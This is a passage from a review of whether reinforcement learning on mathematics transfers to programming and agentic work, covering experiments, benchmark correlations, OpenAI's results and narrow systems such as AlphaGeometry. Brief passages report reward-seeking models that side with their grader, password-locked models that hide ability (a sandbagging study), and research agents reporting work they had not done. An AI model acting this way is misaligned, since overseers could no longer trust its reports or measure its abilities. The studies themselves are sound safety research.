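On IFEval, the RL model's divergence from the base model was 0.019, where zero means no difference, and that of the model trained by SFT on short solutions was 0.283. On MATH-500, the divergences were 0.084 and 0.372. If the base model were evenly split between two tokens, a divergence of 0.02 would correspond to a shift to about 60/40, and one of 0.28 to about 86/14.

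Huan and colleagues also checked how highly the base model ranked each token that the trained models wrote. On average, the RL model's tokens were about one place from the top, compared with 10.6 places for the SFT model's. When asked for a resignation email, the RL model wrote 14 tokens that the base model did not rank first, while the model trained by SFT on long solutions wrote 158.

These numbers are good evidence of preservation. The drift penalty can't explain them, because the researchers had switched it off. The likelier reason is that RL trains a model only on text it generated itself.

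These measures are not evidence about what causes transfer, though. A copy of the base model with no further training would score zero on all of them and gain nothing on any task. A small shift can explain why a model still follows instructions after RL on mathematics, but not why its programming improves. A small shift also gives some support to the assumption in Cheng's theory that features stay fixed, which is closer to true for RL than for SFT.

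### New ability, or more reliable use of an old one

If RL only makes a model choose well among strategies it already has, mathematics training can only bring out programming ability the model gained in pretraining. Researchers test this by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the trained model solves it every time, RL arguably made an existing ability reliable.

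Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that RL models do better when allowed a few attempts, but that base models solve more problems when allowed many. They took this to mean that RL narrows what a model can do. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that much longer training widens the range of problems a model can solve. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and reported that it then always solved some tasks that the original model never solved, however many attempts it made.

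Cheng and colleagues' results are mixed. They gave each model 1,024 attempts per problem before and after RL on mathematics. BoxNet is a task from the Reasoning Gym collection.

| Test | Qwen, Pass@1 (%) | Qwen, Pass@1024 (%) | Gemma, Pass@1 (%) | Gemma, Pass@1024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
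| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100.0 → 97.5 | 39.0 → 38.6 | 97.0 → 97.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

Qwen improved on all six tests with one attempt. With 1,024 attempts, it improved on three and got worse on three, while Gemma improved on only two. On BoxNet, Gemma got worse with one attempt but solved almost twice as many problems with 1,024.

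Most of the differences at 1,024 attempts are too fragile to be conclusive. On AIME 2024, Qwen's score fell because the RL-trained model never correctly answered two questions that the base model had answered correctly three times and once, respectively, in 1,024 attempts. On AIME 2025, the score rose because the trained model correctly answered one question 24 times and another once, while the base model never answered either correctly. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.29%.

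Lucky guesses add to the problem. On AIME, 1,024 random guesses among the 1,000 possible answers would include the right one about 64% of the time. On GPQA Diamond, 16 guesses would include it about 99% of the time, so the base model's perfect score is weak evidence of its knowledge of science. Cheng and colleagues note that checking the reasoning as well as the final answer can change which model scores higher.

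The BoxNet gains are large enough to take more seriously, but they don't prove that RL created a new strategy. Pass@N at a large N depends mostly on the problems that a model almost never solves. If a model's success rate on a problem is $r$, its chance of solving it at least once in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-r)^N$. With 1,024 attempts, that chance is 19% for a success rate of 0.02% and 99% for a success rate of 0.5%. If RL raised the success rate of an existing strategy from 0.02% to 0.5%, the model would therefore appear to have gained a new ability at 1,024 attempts, while Pass@1 would barely change.

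Cheng and colleagues prove that RL can raise or lower coverage by shifting the model's preferences. Coverage falls when RL removes every working strategy on enough problems that the base model could solve occasionally. It rises when RL lifts the success rate above a few in 1,024 on enough problems that the base model almost never solved. They show both effects on individual programming problems, using a model trained with RL on both mathematics and programming. One problem was to add up the differences between all pairs in a long list. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, but the trained model failed every time because its programs were too slow. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the base model failed all 1,024 attempts and the trained model succeeded in 74.

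Part of the dispute is about what counts as having an ability. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in a strict sense it already has every strategy it could write down. But for a person using the model, a strategy that appears once in a million attempts is absent, and training that makes it common has added an ability. The same is true for anyone who wants a model trained on mathematics to stay weak in other areas, because the danger depends on what the model can do reliably.

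How often a skill succeeds during training limits how much RL can strengthen it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tests this in a game where an agent opens chests, usually with a key, and does best if it switches to another method when the key fails. When switching succeeded often enough in training, RL closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible play on new problems. When switching seldom succeeded, RL strengthened the model's existing preference for the key and left it performing worse than before training. Contest mathematics provides no such feedback, so RL on it may fail to reinforce the habit of changing course. That would help explain the small gains on agentic tasks, although the game experiment did not involve mathematics.

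Liu and colleagues have a more specific idea of what RL on mathematics reinforces. They measured how uncertain a small distilled model was about each token in 1,024 answers it wrote to mathematics problems. The most uncertain tokens were mostly words that steer an argument, and the least uncertain were mostly facts or the endings of words. They argue that RL should change the steering words and leave the factual ones alone, and they built a training method that lets the model drift more on uncertain tokens than on certain ones. They report that it raised scores both with one attempt and with several. This would fit with training on mathematics transferring to programming, which uses the same connecting steps, but not to law and medicine, which depend more on facts.

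### Longer thinking as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation is that RL teaches a model to think for longer, and that longer thinking helps with any hard question. If so, the training subject would matter little.

Mistral's engineers attribute the improvement from RL mainly to longer answers, and their analysis of weights in *Magistral* is the best evidence for this. They saved copies of a 24-billion-parameter model during RL and used principal component analysis to find the two main directions in which its weights had moved. They then shifted the finished model's weights by various amounts along those directions, had each shifted model write 8,192 answers, and measured the average reward and length. Along one direction, reward and length rose together until the answers hit the length limit. Between about 1,500 and 8,000 tokens, reward rose with the logarithm of length, so going from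 2,000 to 4,000 tokens raised reward about as much as going from 4,000 to 8,000.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) supports the idea that training makes a simple change to the model. It found that most of the gain in reasoning remains if one keeps only the rank-1 part of the change to each table of weights, which is the part that can be written as a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. Such a simple change looks more like strengthening a general tendency than storing thousands of mathematical techniques.

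The length account fits several results well. It predicts gains on contest programming and graduate science, where thinking helps, and little change in instruction-following or function calling, as Mistral found. It also explains why Chen's 7-billion-parameter model at Nvidia got worse under a tight length limit and improved quickly once the limit was raised.

However, Mistral measured reward on the kind of problem used in training, so the analysis doesn't show that length drives gains on other tasks. Mistral also did not report how much of the total movement the two directions capture. Long reasoning isn't enough for transfer, since SFT on long solutions made Huan and colleagues' model reason at length and improved its mathematics but lowered its programming score. In several other experiments, the gains came partly from fewer answers reaching the length limit, and the Kimi model improved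 at software tasks while taking fewer steps.

The explanations based on length and strategy choice can both be right. Thinking for longer, checking a result and trying a second approach can all count as strategies in Cheng's sense, and unlike a trick for summing a series, they work on nearly every hard problem. In the theory, RL on mathematics can strengthen these strategies without harming other tasks. Transfer then depends on how much of the training goes into general habits and how much into methods that only suit mathematics.

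### Why varied training favours general habits

Recent work on RL treats transfer as a question of which traits spread during training. A trait is anything that some of a model's answers have and others lack, such as checking the result. GRPO indirectly rewards traits that are more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and checks its working in eight of them. Six of those eight are right, against four of the other eight. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.625. The advantages (each attempt's reward minus the mean) add up to +1 for the checked attempts and −1 for the unchecked ones. The update therefore makes checking more common, even though the reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

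*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes such changes with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with success. In a small simulated model trained with GRPO, the researchers varied how strongly a trait was correlated with answer quality without changing the reward. Positively correlated traits spread, and negatively correlated ones died out.

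Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has a similar aim. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and checks it against real RL runs. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

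Training on varied subjects can reinforce a general habit more than a subject-specific trick, even if the trick works better in its own subject. As a rough illustration, suppose a geometry trick gains two units of support from each update on geometry, while the habit of checking work gains one unit from each update on any subject. After 1,000 updates on geometry alone, the trick has 2,000 units and checking has 1,000. If the 1,000 updates are instead spread evenly over ten subjects, the trick has 200 and checking still has 1,000.

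The experiments only partly support this explanation. Mixing Countdown with varied mathematics problems removed most of the harm that training on Countdown alone did to coding ability, but adding programming problems to Cheng's mathematics set further lowered instruction-following and tool-use performance. Variety within reasoning tasks therefore doesn't protect every other ability.

A habit that transfers to every task can be undesirable. Van der Weij and colleagues give the example of reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader wants and supplies that, whatever the task. An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, reaches the same conclusion from a toy model in which reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is varied enough, even if it starts out very rare. By this reasoning, training on mathematics alone should favour reward-seeking less than training on a wide range of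 tasks would, though a mathematics set with many kinds of problem is itself varied.

The evidence that ordinary RL produces reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught models from different stages of an RL run that their grader and another authority wanted different things. Models with more RL sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and found no such effect. This result limits how widely the first one applies, but it comes from a small project on one model and does not overturn the earlier finding.

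## What the strongest systems of 2025 and 2026 show

The companies that build the strongest models keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot compare such a model before and after RL on mathematics. The remaining evidence is indirect. Developers have made statements about their training, OpenAI has described how its agents found one famous proof, and researchers have compared the scores of many models on many tests.

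### What OpenAI said about its contest results

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which is gold-medal level. It worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. In an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei wrote that the result came "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but from advances in general-purpose RL and in using more computation at answer time. His colleague Jerry Tworek wrote on X that the team had done "very little IMO-specific work" and had simply kept training its general-purpose base models, according to the AI news site The Decoder (2025).

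OpenAI then entered two programming contests. At the International Olympiad in Informatics, for high-school students, it used an ensemble (several models whose answers compete for submission) and finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants. It had trained a custom model for this contest in earlier years but did not this time. The Decoder reported that Noam Brown of OpenAI said the best model in the ensemble was the one that had won gold in mathematics. In September, an ensemble of GPT-5 and an experimental model solved all 12 problems at the ICPC, the leading university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad: "we did not train any model specifically for the ICPC". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, credited all these results to one family of general reasoning models, in a post that the cryptocurrency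 exchange OKX republished.

A model that nobody trained specifically for the ICPC may still have practised on thousands of problems from other programming contests, as DeepSeek's R1 did. "General-purpose" describes the method and the model's intended use, and OpenAI did not list which subjects it trained the model on. The same model may therefore have excelled in mathematics and programming because it trained on both.

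The Decoder noted that three general reasoning models available at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and OpenAI's own o3, did not reach even a bronze medal on the same IMO problems, so being a general model was not enough. Something in the newer model's training or its use of computation made the difference, and OpenAI did not disclose whether the training included more mathematics.

The statements are better evidence that a developer doesn't have to choose between mathematics and programming. OpenAI's results show that one frontier model can be among the best in the world at both, and that the company could drop its specialised programming model without losing ground. The controlled experiments might suggest otherwise, because some of their small models lost programming ability after RL on mathematics.

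### A proof found by 10,000 agents

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as among the hardest in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. The proof shows that it can, because when a smooth force pushes a fluid that starts at rest, the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time while its total energy stays finite.

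According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), on 1 September the company put agents that ran a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they worked in groups whose members could message each other. OpenAI gave different groups different versions of each problem, so some tried to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations always have smooth solutions, while others tried to prove that they sometimes don't.

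Nearly 100 agents first solved a related question, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents onto it from the other problems, and gave them the earlier solution. They also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded ran about 10,000 agents at once and finished about 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

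The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, or about 48,000 tokens per message. Most of the experiments described earlier allowed fewer tokens than that for a whole answer. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the executives estimated the cost at "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million.

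This task was both mathematical and agentic. The agents had to divide the work, use tools, read one another's results, and keep working for days. Contest problems give a model little practice at any of that. If developers now train models on research problems in this way, RL on mathematics already includes training as an agent, and asking whether one transfers to the other makes less sense than it did for the small models. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trains models this way.

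The result doesn't show whether mathematical or agentic ability came first. The new model was strong on OpenAI's benchmarks in general, including mathematics, and its agentic skills may have come from separate training on software work. Training on long tool-using tasks could also have improved its mathematics. OpenAI did not report how a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens, so it is also unclear how much using multiple agents helped.

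OpenAI's staff supplied some of the judgement by choosing the problems, deciding which to abandon and telling groups of agents to explore different approaches. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as directed by the company's mathematicians. The problem also had an exact test of success, since Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, and most agentic work has no such test.

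A dispute over credit shows that even a developer can find it hard to say what its model learned from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on related equations, and OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that turned out to be about them. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It also says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely.

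### Why scores on mathematics and agentic tests rise together

Models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well on most other tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 over all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 as if they were people taking a battery of psychological tests. All 28 pairs among eight of the benchmarks were positively correlated.

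It is tempting to read these figures as transfer, but pretraining alone could produce them. Suppose that a model's mathematics score $M$ and its agentic score $A$ both depend on a shared quantity $S$, which stands for the model's size, the quality of its pretraining data and anything else that makes it better all round. Each score also depends on training aimed at that ability, $u$ for mathematics and $v$ for agentic tasks:

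$$M = S + u, \qquad A = S + v$$

If $u$ and $v$ are unrelated to each other and to $S$, and each has variance $\sigma^2$ across models, then the correlation between the two scores is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S) + \sigma^2}$$

When the variance of $S$ is three times that of the specific training, the correlation is 0.75. That is close to Epoch AI's median, even though mathematics training has no effect on agentic ability in this example. If half of the benefit of mathematics training carries over, so that $A = S + u/2 + v$, the correlation rises to 0.85. But it would also be 0.85 with no transfer if the variance of $S$ were 5.7 times that of the specific training, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the correlation alone.

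The spread of release dates makes this worse. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. In the formula, mixing old and new models makes $\mathrm{Var}(S)$ large. Among models of the same age and size, $\mathrm{Var}(S)$ might be only a third of $\sigma^2$, which would make the correlation 0.25.

#### What is left after the shared factor

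A more informative question is whether models of similar overall strength trade mathematics against agentic work. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at this with principal component analysis, the method that other researchers used on hidden states and weights. The first component, a weighted sum of benchmark scores in which all the main weights are positive, captures about half the variation among models. The second is only borderline significant. These are its largest weights:

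| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | office work in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
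| VideoMME | understanding videos | −0.35 |

A high score on this component means a model is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its overall strength would suggest. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were from OpenAI.

Epoch AI uses the result to compare two explanations of the shared factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so raising it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced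 mathematics as a by-product.

This evidence is weak. The first component's weights are positive, so the second was guaranteed to have some negative ones. Three versions of GPT-4o are among the five lowest-scoring models, and GPT-4o was weak at contest mathematics, so the component probably separates agentic skill from vision more than from mathematics. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers' priorities may have changed since. Epoch AI also estimated many missing scores from those of similar models.

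The choice of benchmarks matters too. The *ADELE technical blog*, from a project on evaluating AI systems, criticises studies that find only one to three underlying abilities in language models. It attributes these findings partly to changes in which models researchers test and partly to benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task, noting that Epoch AI used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. A "general" factor drawn from such tests would naturally look closely related to mathematics.

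#### The jump after September 2024

The timing of progress is somewhat better evidence than the correlations. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and reports that, after OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress also sped up on a mathematics index and on the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast.

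So agentic ability began to grow faster at about the same time as mathematical ability, as we would expect if RL on mathematics transferred strongly. But the developers of reasoning models also applied RL to programming and, increasingly, to agentic tasks, and they spent more on computation. Since METR's tasks are mostly software work, direct training on software could explain the acceleration without any transfer from mathematics.

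### Where the strongest agents are uneven

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. Of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% unaided, a figure also reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that serves a trained model to users.

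This 54-point gap lies within one company's work, while OpenAI's models are solving famous mathematical problems. Strength in mathematics evidently doesn't bring every agentic skill to the same level. The figures are weaker evidence about whether mathematics training helps at all, because the two kinds of task may differ in difficulty. Mathematics training could have raised both success rates by the same amount and still left them far apart. Researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, so 46% is not the share of all research that agents could do.

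The agents did far better at watching training runs than at inference code, even though inference code is among the easier things to test. Engineers can measure whether it runs, how fast it is and whether the outputs match, while watching a training run takes some judgement about what looks wrong. The pattern therefore doesn't fit a simple division between work that is easy to check and work that isn't.

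### Two readings of the same progress

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that mathematics shows what will soon happen in AI research, citing how quickly models went from struggling with high-school competitions to solving a Millennium problem. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He attributes the recent results in mathematics to persistence and the ability to connect ideas from many fields, and thinks AI research rewards the same strengths. For instance, most of the ideas behind the transformer, the design that nearly all language models use, were available about two years before anyone combined them.

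The philosopher Toby Ord sees little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that the systems solved a Millennium problem without that ability, and that AI companies need it less than mathematicians do because they mostly want a training recipe that measurably works, rather than understanding. Patel also cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier.

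Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended ones. Mathematics with computer-checked proofs is the clearest example of an easily verified task.

Their main evidence is an experiment they ran with a larger team. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, one question per agent, and asked each paper's authors to review the result. Each agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra credit for running experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rated the results 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

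The logs show why the agents failed. They proposed directions much like those of the human researchers, then dismissed them after tests on small, hand-made datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They spent less than half their budgets, so a lack of money doesn't explain the failure. A repeat on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same faults.

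In the Navier–Stokes project, OpenAI's staff did several things that these agents did badly. They decided which problem was worth pursuing, moved effort away from the others and spread good ideas between groups. The model could therefore still have a real weakness in open-ended judgement, even though it was much stronger than the ones Kirgis and colleagues tested.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and had their own preferred answers. But later tests on more questions gave similar results. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a benchmark in which scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for follow-up research and the conditions a good paper must meet. Nine frontier agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported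 work the agent had not done or numbers that contradicted its own records.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found a similar shortfall on a task closer to Patel's case. They asked frontier agents to invent a training method as good as a recently published one, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of that method's gain. Patel's argument relies on AI research having measurable results, but the agents did poorly even though this task's result was measurable. A clear measure of success evidently isn't enough to make a research problem easy, although until recently it wasn't enough in hard mathematics either.

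In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Patel repeats a long-held view that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive at real jobs as a result.

The two readings lead to different expectations about transfer. If persistence and the ability to connect ideas produced the mathematical results, a model that acquires them through mathematics should also get better at AI research, since neither is specific to mathematics, and its gains in the two fields should track each other fairly closely. On the view of Kapoor and colleagues, such a model might well improve at contest programming and other work that a program can check, as the small models often did. It would still misjudge when a question is settled or an approach has failed, so getting better at mathematics would widen the gap between its engineering and research abilities.

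Patel's forecast could come true without any transfer, though. Developers could train models directly on AI research wherever they can measure the results, as they did with mathematics. In Epoch AI's contingent world, every ability improves this way. Rapid progress in both subjects would then be evidence of how much developers spent on each. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests on newer models, but a better score would not show whether transfer or direct training caused the improvement.

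## Ways to keep a strong mathematical model narrow

Training a general model on mathematics alone does not make it narrow. RL tends to preserve what a model learned in pretraining, and in the experiment by Huan and colleagues it even raised the scores on all eight tests outside mathematics. SFT causes more forgetting, but the developer can't choose what the model forgets. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, SFT made the Qwen model much worse at following instructions but slightly better at planning questions, which doesn't help a developer who wants a model that is good at mathematics but can't plan.

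A low score also doesn't prove that an ability has gone. Li and colleagues recovered nearly all of an apparent 13-point loss in programming by changing the fixed text around each question. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations without the password often restored full performance. Training on one kind of task sometimes brought back other locked abilities too.

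Neither Huan's team nor Cheng's reports retraining its SFT models, so we don't know how quickly the models' lost scores would return. Because hidden abilities can come back so easily, a developer who wants a narrow model would do better to keep other abilities out from the start or build a new model without them.

### Starting with a model that has seen only mathematics

The language model inside AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in plane geometry, is the clearest example of a model that started narrow. A conventional program, the deduction engine, applies fixed rules to a problem's premises until it reaches the goal or runs out of new facts. If it runs out, the language model proposes an extra construction, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine tries again. The search keeps up to 512 candidate sequences of constructions and runs for at most 16 rounds.

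In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained this language model from scratch on computer-generated proofs. They sampled nearly a billion random sets of premises, ran the engine on them, and traced each conclusion back to the premises it needed. Some proofs needed points that the theorem did not mention, and the model learned to propose constructions from these proofs. Removing duplicates left 100 million theorems with proofs, 9 million of which needed an extra construction. The model trained first on all of them and then on the 9 million alone.

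They tested the system on 30 geometry problems from the IMO, on which an average gold medallist would solve about 26.

| Method | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions proposed by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with rules of thumb written by people | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry without the first training stage | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without the second training stage | 23 |
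| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

GPT-4, a general model, added one problem to what the engine could solve alone, while the narrow model added eleven. The narrow model has only 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 tokens for a formal language of geometry. It cannot read a request for a computer program, so the usual tests outside mathematics don't apply to it. Further training could presumably turn it into a different kind of model, but its knowledge of geometry would help very little.

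*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, AlphaGeometry 2, and tests whether broader mathematical training helps a geometry model. It compares a model trained from scratch on synthetic geometry with a 3.3-billion-parameter Gemini model that had already trained on public mathematics data. The pretrained model began with a lower error, but this advantage disappeared after about 200 billion tokens of geometry, and the two models solved a similar number of IMO problems. They proposed slightly different constructions, so using them together helped a little. The full system solved 42 of 50 IMO problems, and its deduction engine alone solved 16.

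This strength covers a small part of mathematics. The first AlphaGeometry's formal language could express 66% of the IMO's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. The second's could express 88%, but still not inequalities or three-dimensional figures. Extending the method to another field requires a formal description of its objects, a way to sample random premises, a strong deduction engine, and a procedure for tracing conclusions back. Trinh and colleagues note that combinatorics still lacks good formal descriptions. People also had to translate each problem into the formal language. Chervonyi and colleagues automated this step with Gemini, which correctly translated 33 of 44 problems, so a narrow solver may need a general model to translate its problems.

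#### AlphaProof

AlphaProof covers more of mathematics, but its model started with broader training. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes a pretrained language model combined with AlphaZero, the RL method that learned chess and Go through self-play. AlphaProof searches over possible proof steps for a statement in Lean, and each proof that Lean accepts is used to train the model for harder problems. Because few formal problems existed, DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into Lean.

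The company published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025. According to *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, the proof network has 3 billion parameters and went through three stages of training:

- pretraining on 300 billion tokens
- SFT on 300,000 examples of a proof state and the step that a person took next
- RL on 80 million formal statements produced by automatic translation

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) adds that the pretraining text consisted of code and mathematics. (Its figure of 30 billion parameters for the network is probably a misprint.) The pretraining text was about one-fiftieth the size of DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens and apparently lacked the general web text from which a model learns about people and everyday affairs.

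AlphaProof outputs only steps in Lean proofs, but its network was trained on a large amount of code before it proved anything, and Lean is itself a programming language. The network might therefore program competently after a little retraining, though DeepMind's announcement reports no tests outside mathematics.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. It failed on both combinatorics problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, for a combined 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours. A year later, OpenAI's general model reached gold-medal level under the contestants' rules. A developer who chose the narrow route in 2024 would have fallen behind in contest mathematics as a whole,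 though the contests and computing budgets differed, so this doesn't prove that narrowness held AlphaProof back.

### Choosing what goes into pretraining

A model that must understand all of mathematics probably needs a good deal of ordinary text, but a developer can still leave some kinds out. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*. They sorted a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens into seven domains, including web pages, code and mathematics, and pretrained separate models on the full mixture, the mixture without code, and the mixture without mathematics. The total number of training tokens stayed the same, so more text from the remaining domains replaced the removed text.

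The table gives results for the paper's 5- and 1-billion-parameter models. The averages are simple means of the individual test scores and differ somewhat from those the paper reports.

| Model | Pretraining data | Mathematics, 7 tests (%) | Programming, 10 tests (%) | MATH-500 (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | Everything | 42.5 | 34.1 | 38.0 | 48.8 |
| 5 billion | No code | 43.9 | 22.2 | 45.4 | 25.0 |
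| 5 billion | No mathematics | 26.9 | 33.0 | 11.6 | 49.4 |
| 1 billion | Everything | 24.1 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 24.4 |
| 1 billion | No code | 25.4 | 11.0 | 25.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 billion | No mathematics | 11.3 | 17.3 | 3.0 | 9.2 |

The models trained without code scored slightly higher in mathematics, perhaps because their training included more mathematics in place of code. Programming scores fell by about a third in the larger model and almost half in the smaller one, but the larger model could still solve a quarter of the HumanEval exercises.

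The "no code" models were still trained on plenty of code. Zhao and colleagues removed only standalone programs, mostly from GitHub, and kept documents that mix code with explanation, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. They wanted to separate the effect of programs from that of mixed text. A developer who wanted a model that can't program would have to remove the mixed documents too, and the researchers suspect that such documents are what improves reasoning. Removing both kinds of document could therefore reduce mathematical ability more than the table suggests.

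The same difficulty appears in their method for selecting better mathematics data. They trained a simple text classifier to tell code from ordinary web text and ran it over their mathematics collection. The documents it classified as code-like had explicit steps, subgoals and layout. Replacing some of the ordinary mathematics with these documents, without increasing the total, raised average mathematics scores by 17.6% in relative terms, and scores on olympiad problems by far more. A filter that removed everything resembling code would therefore discard some of the most useful mathematics.

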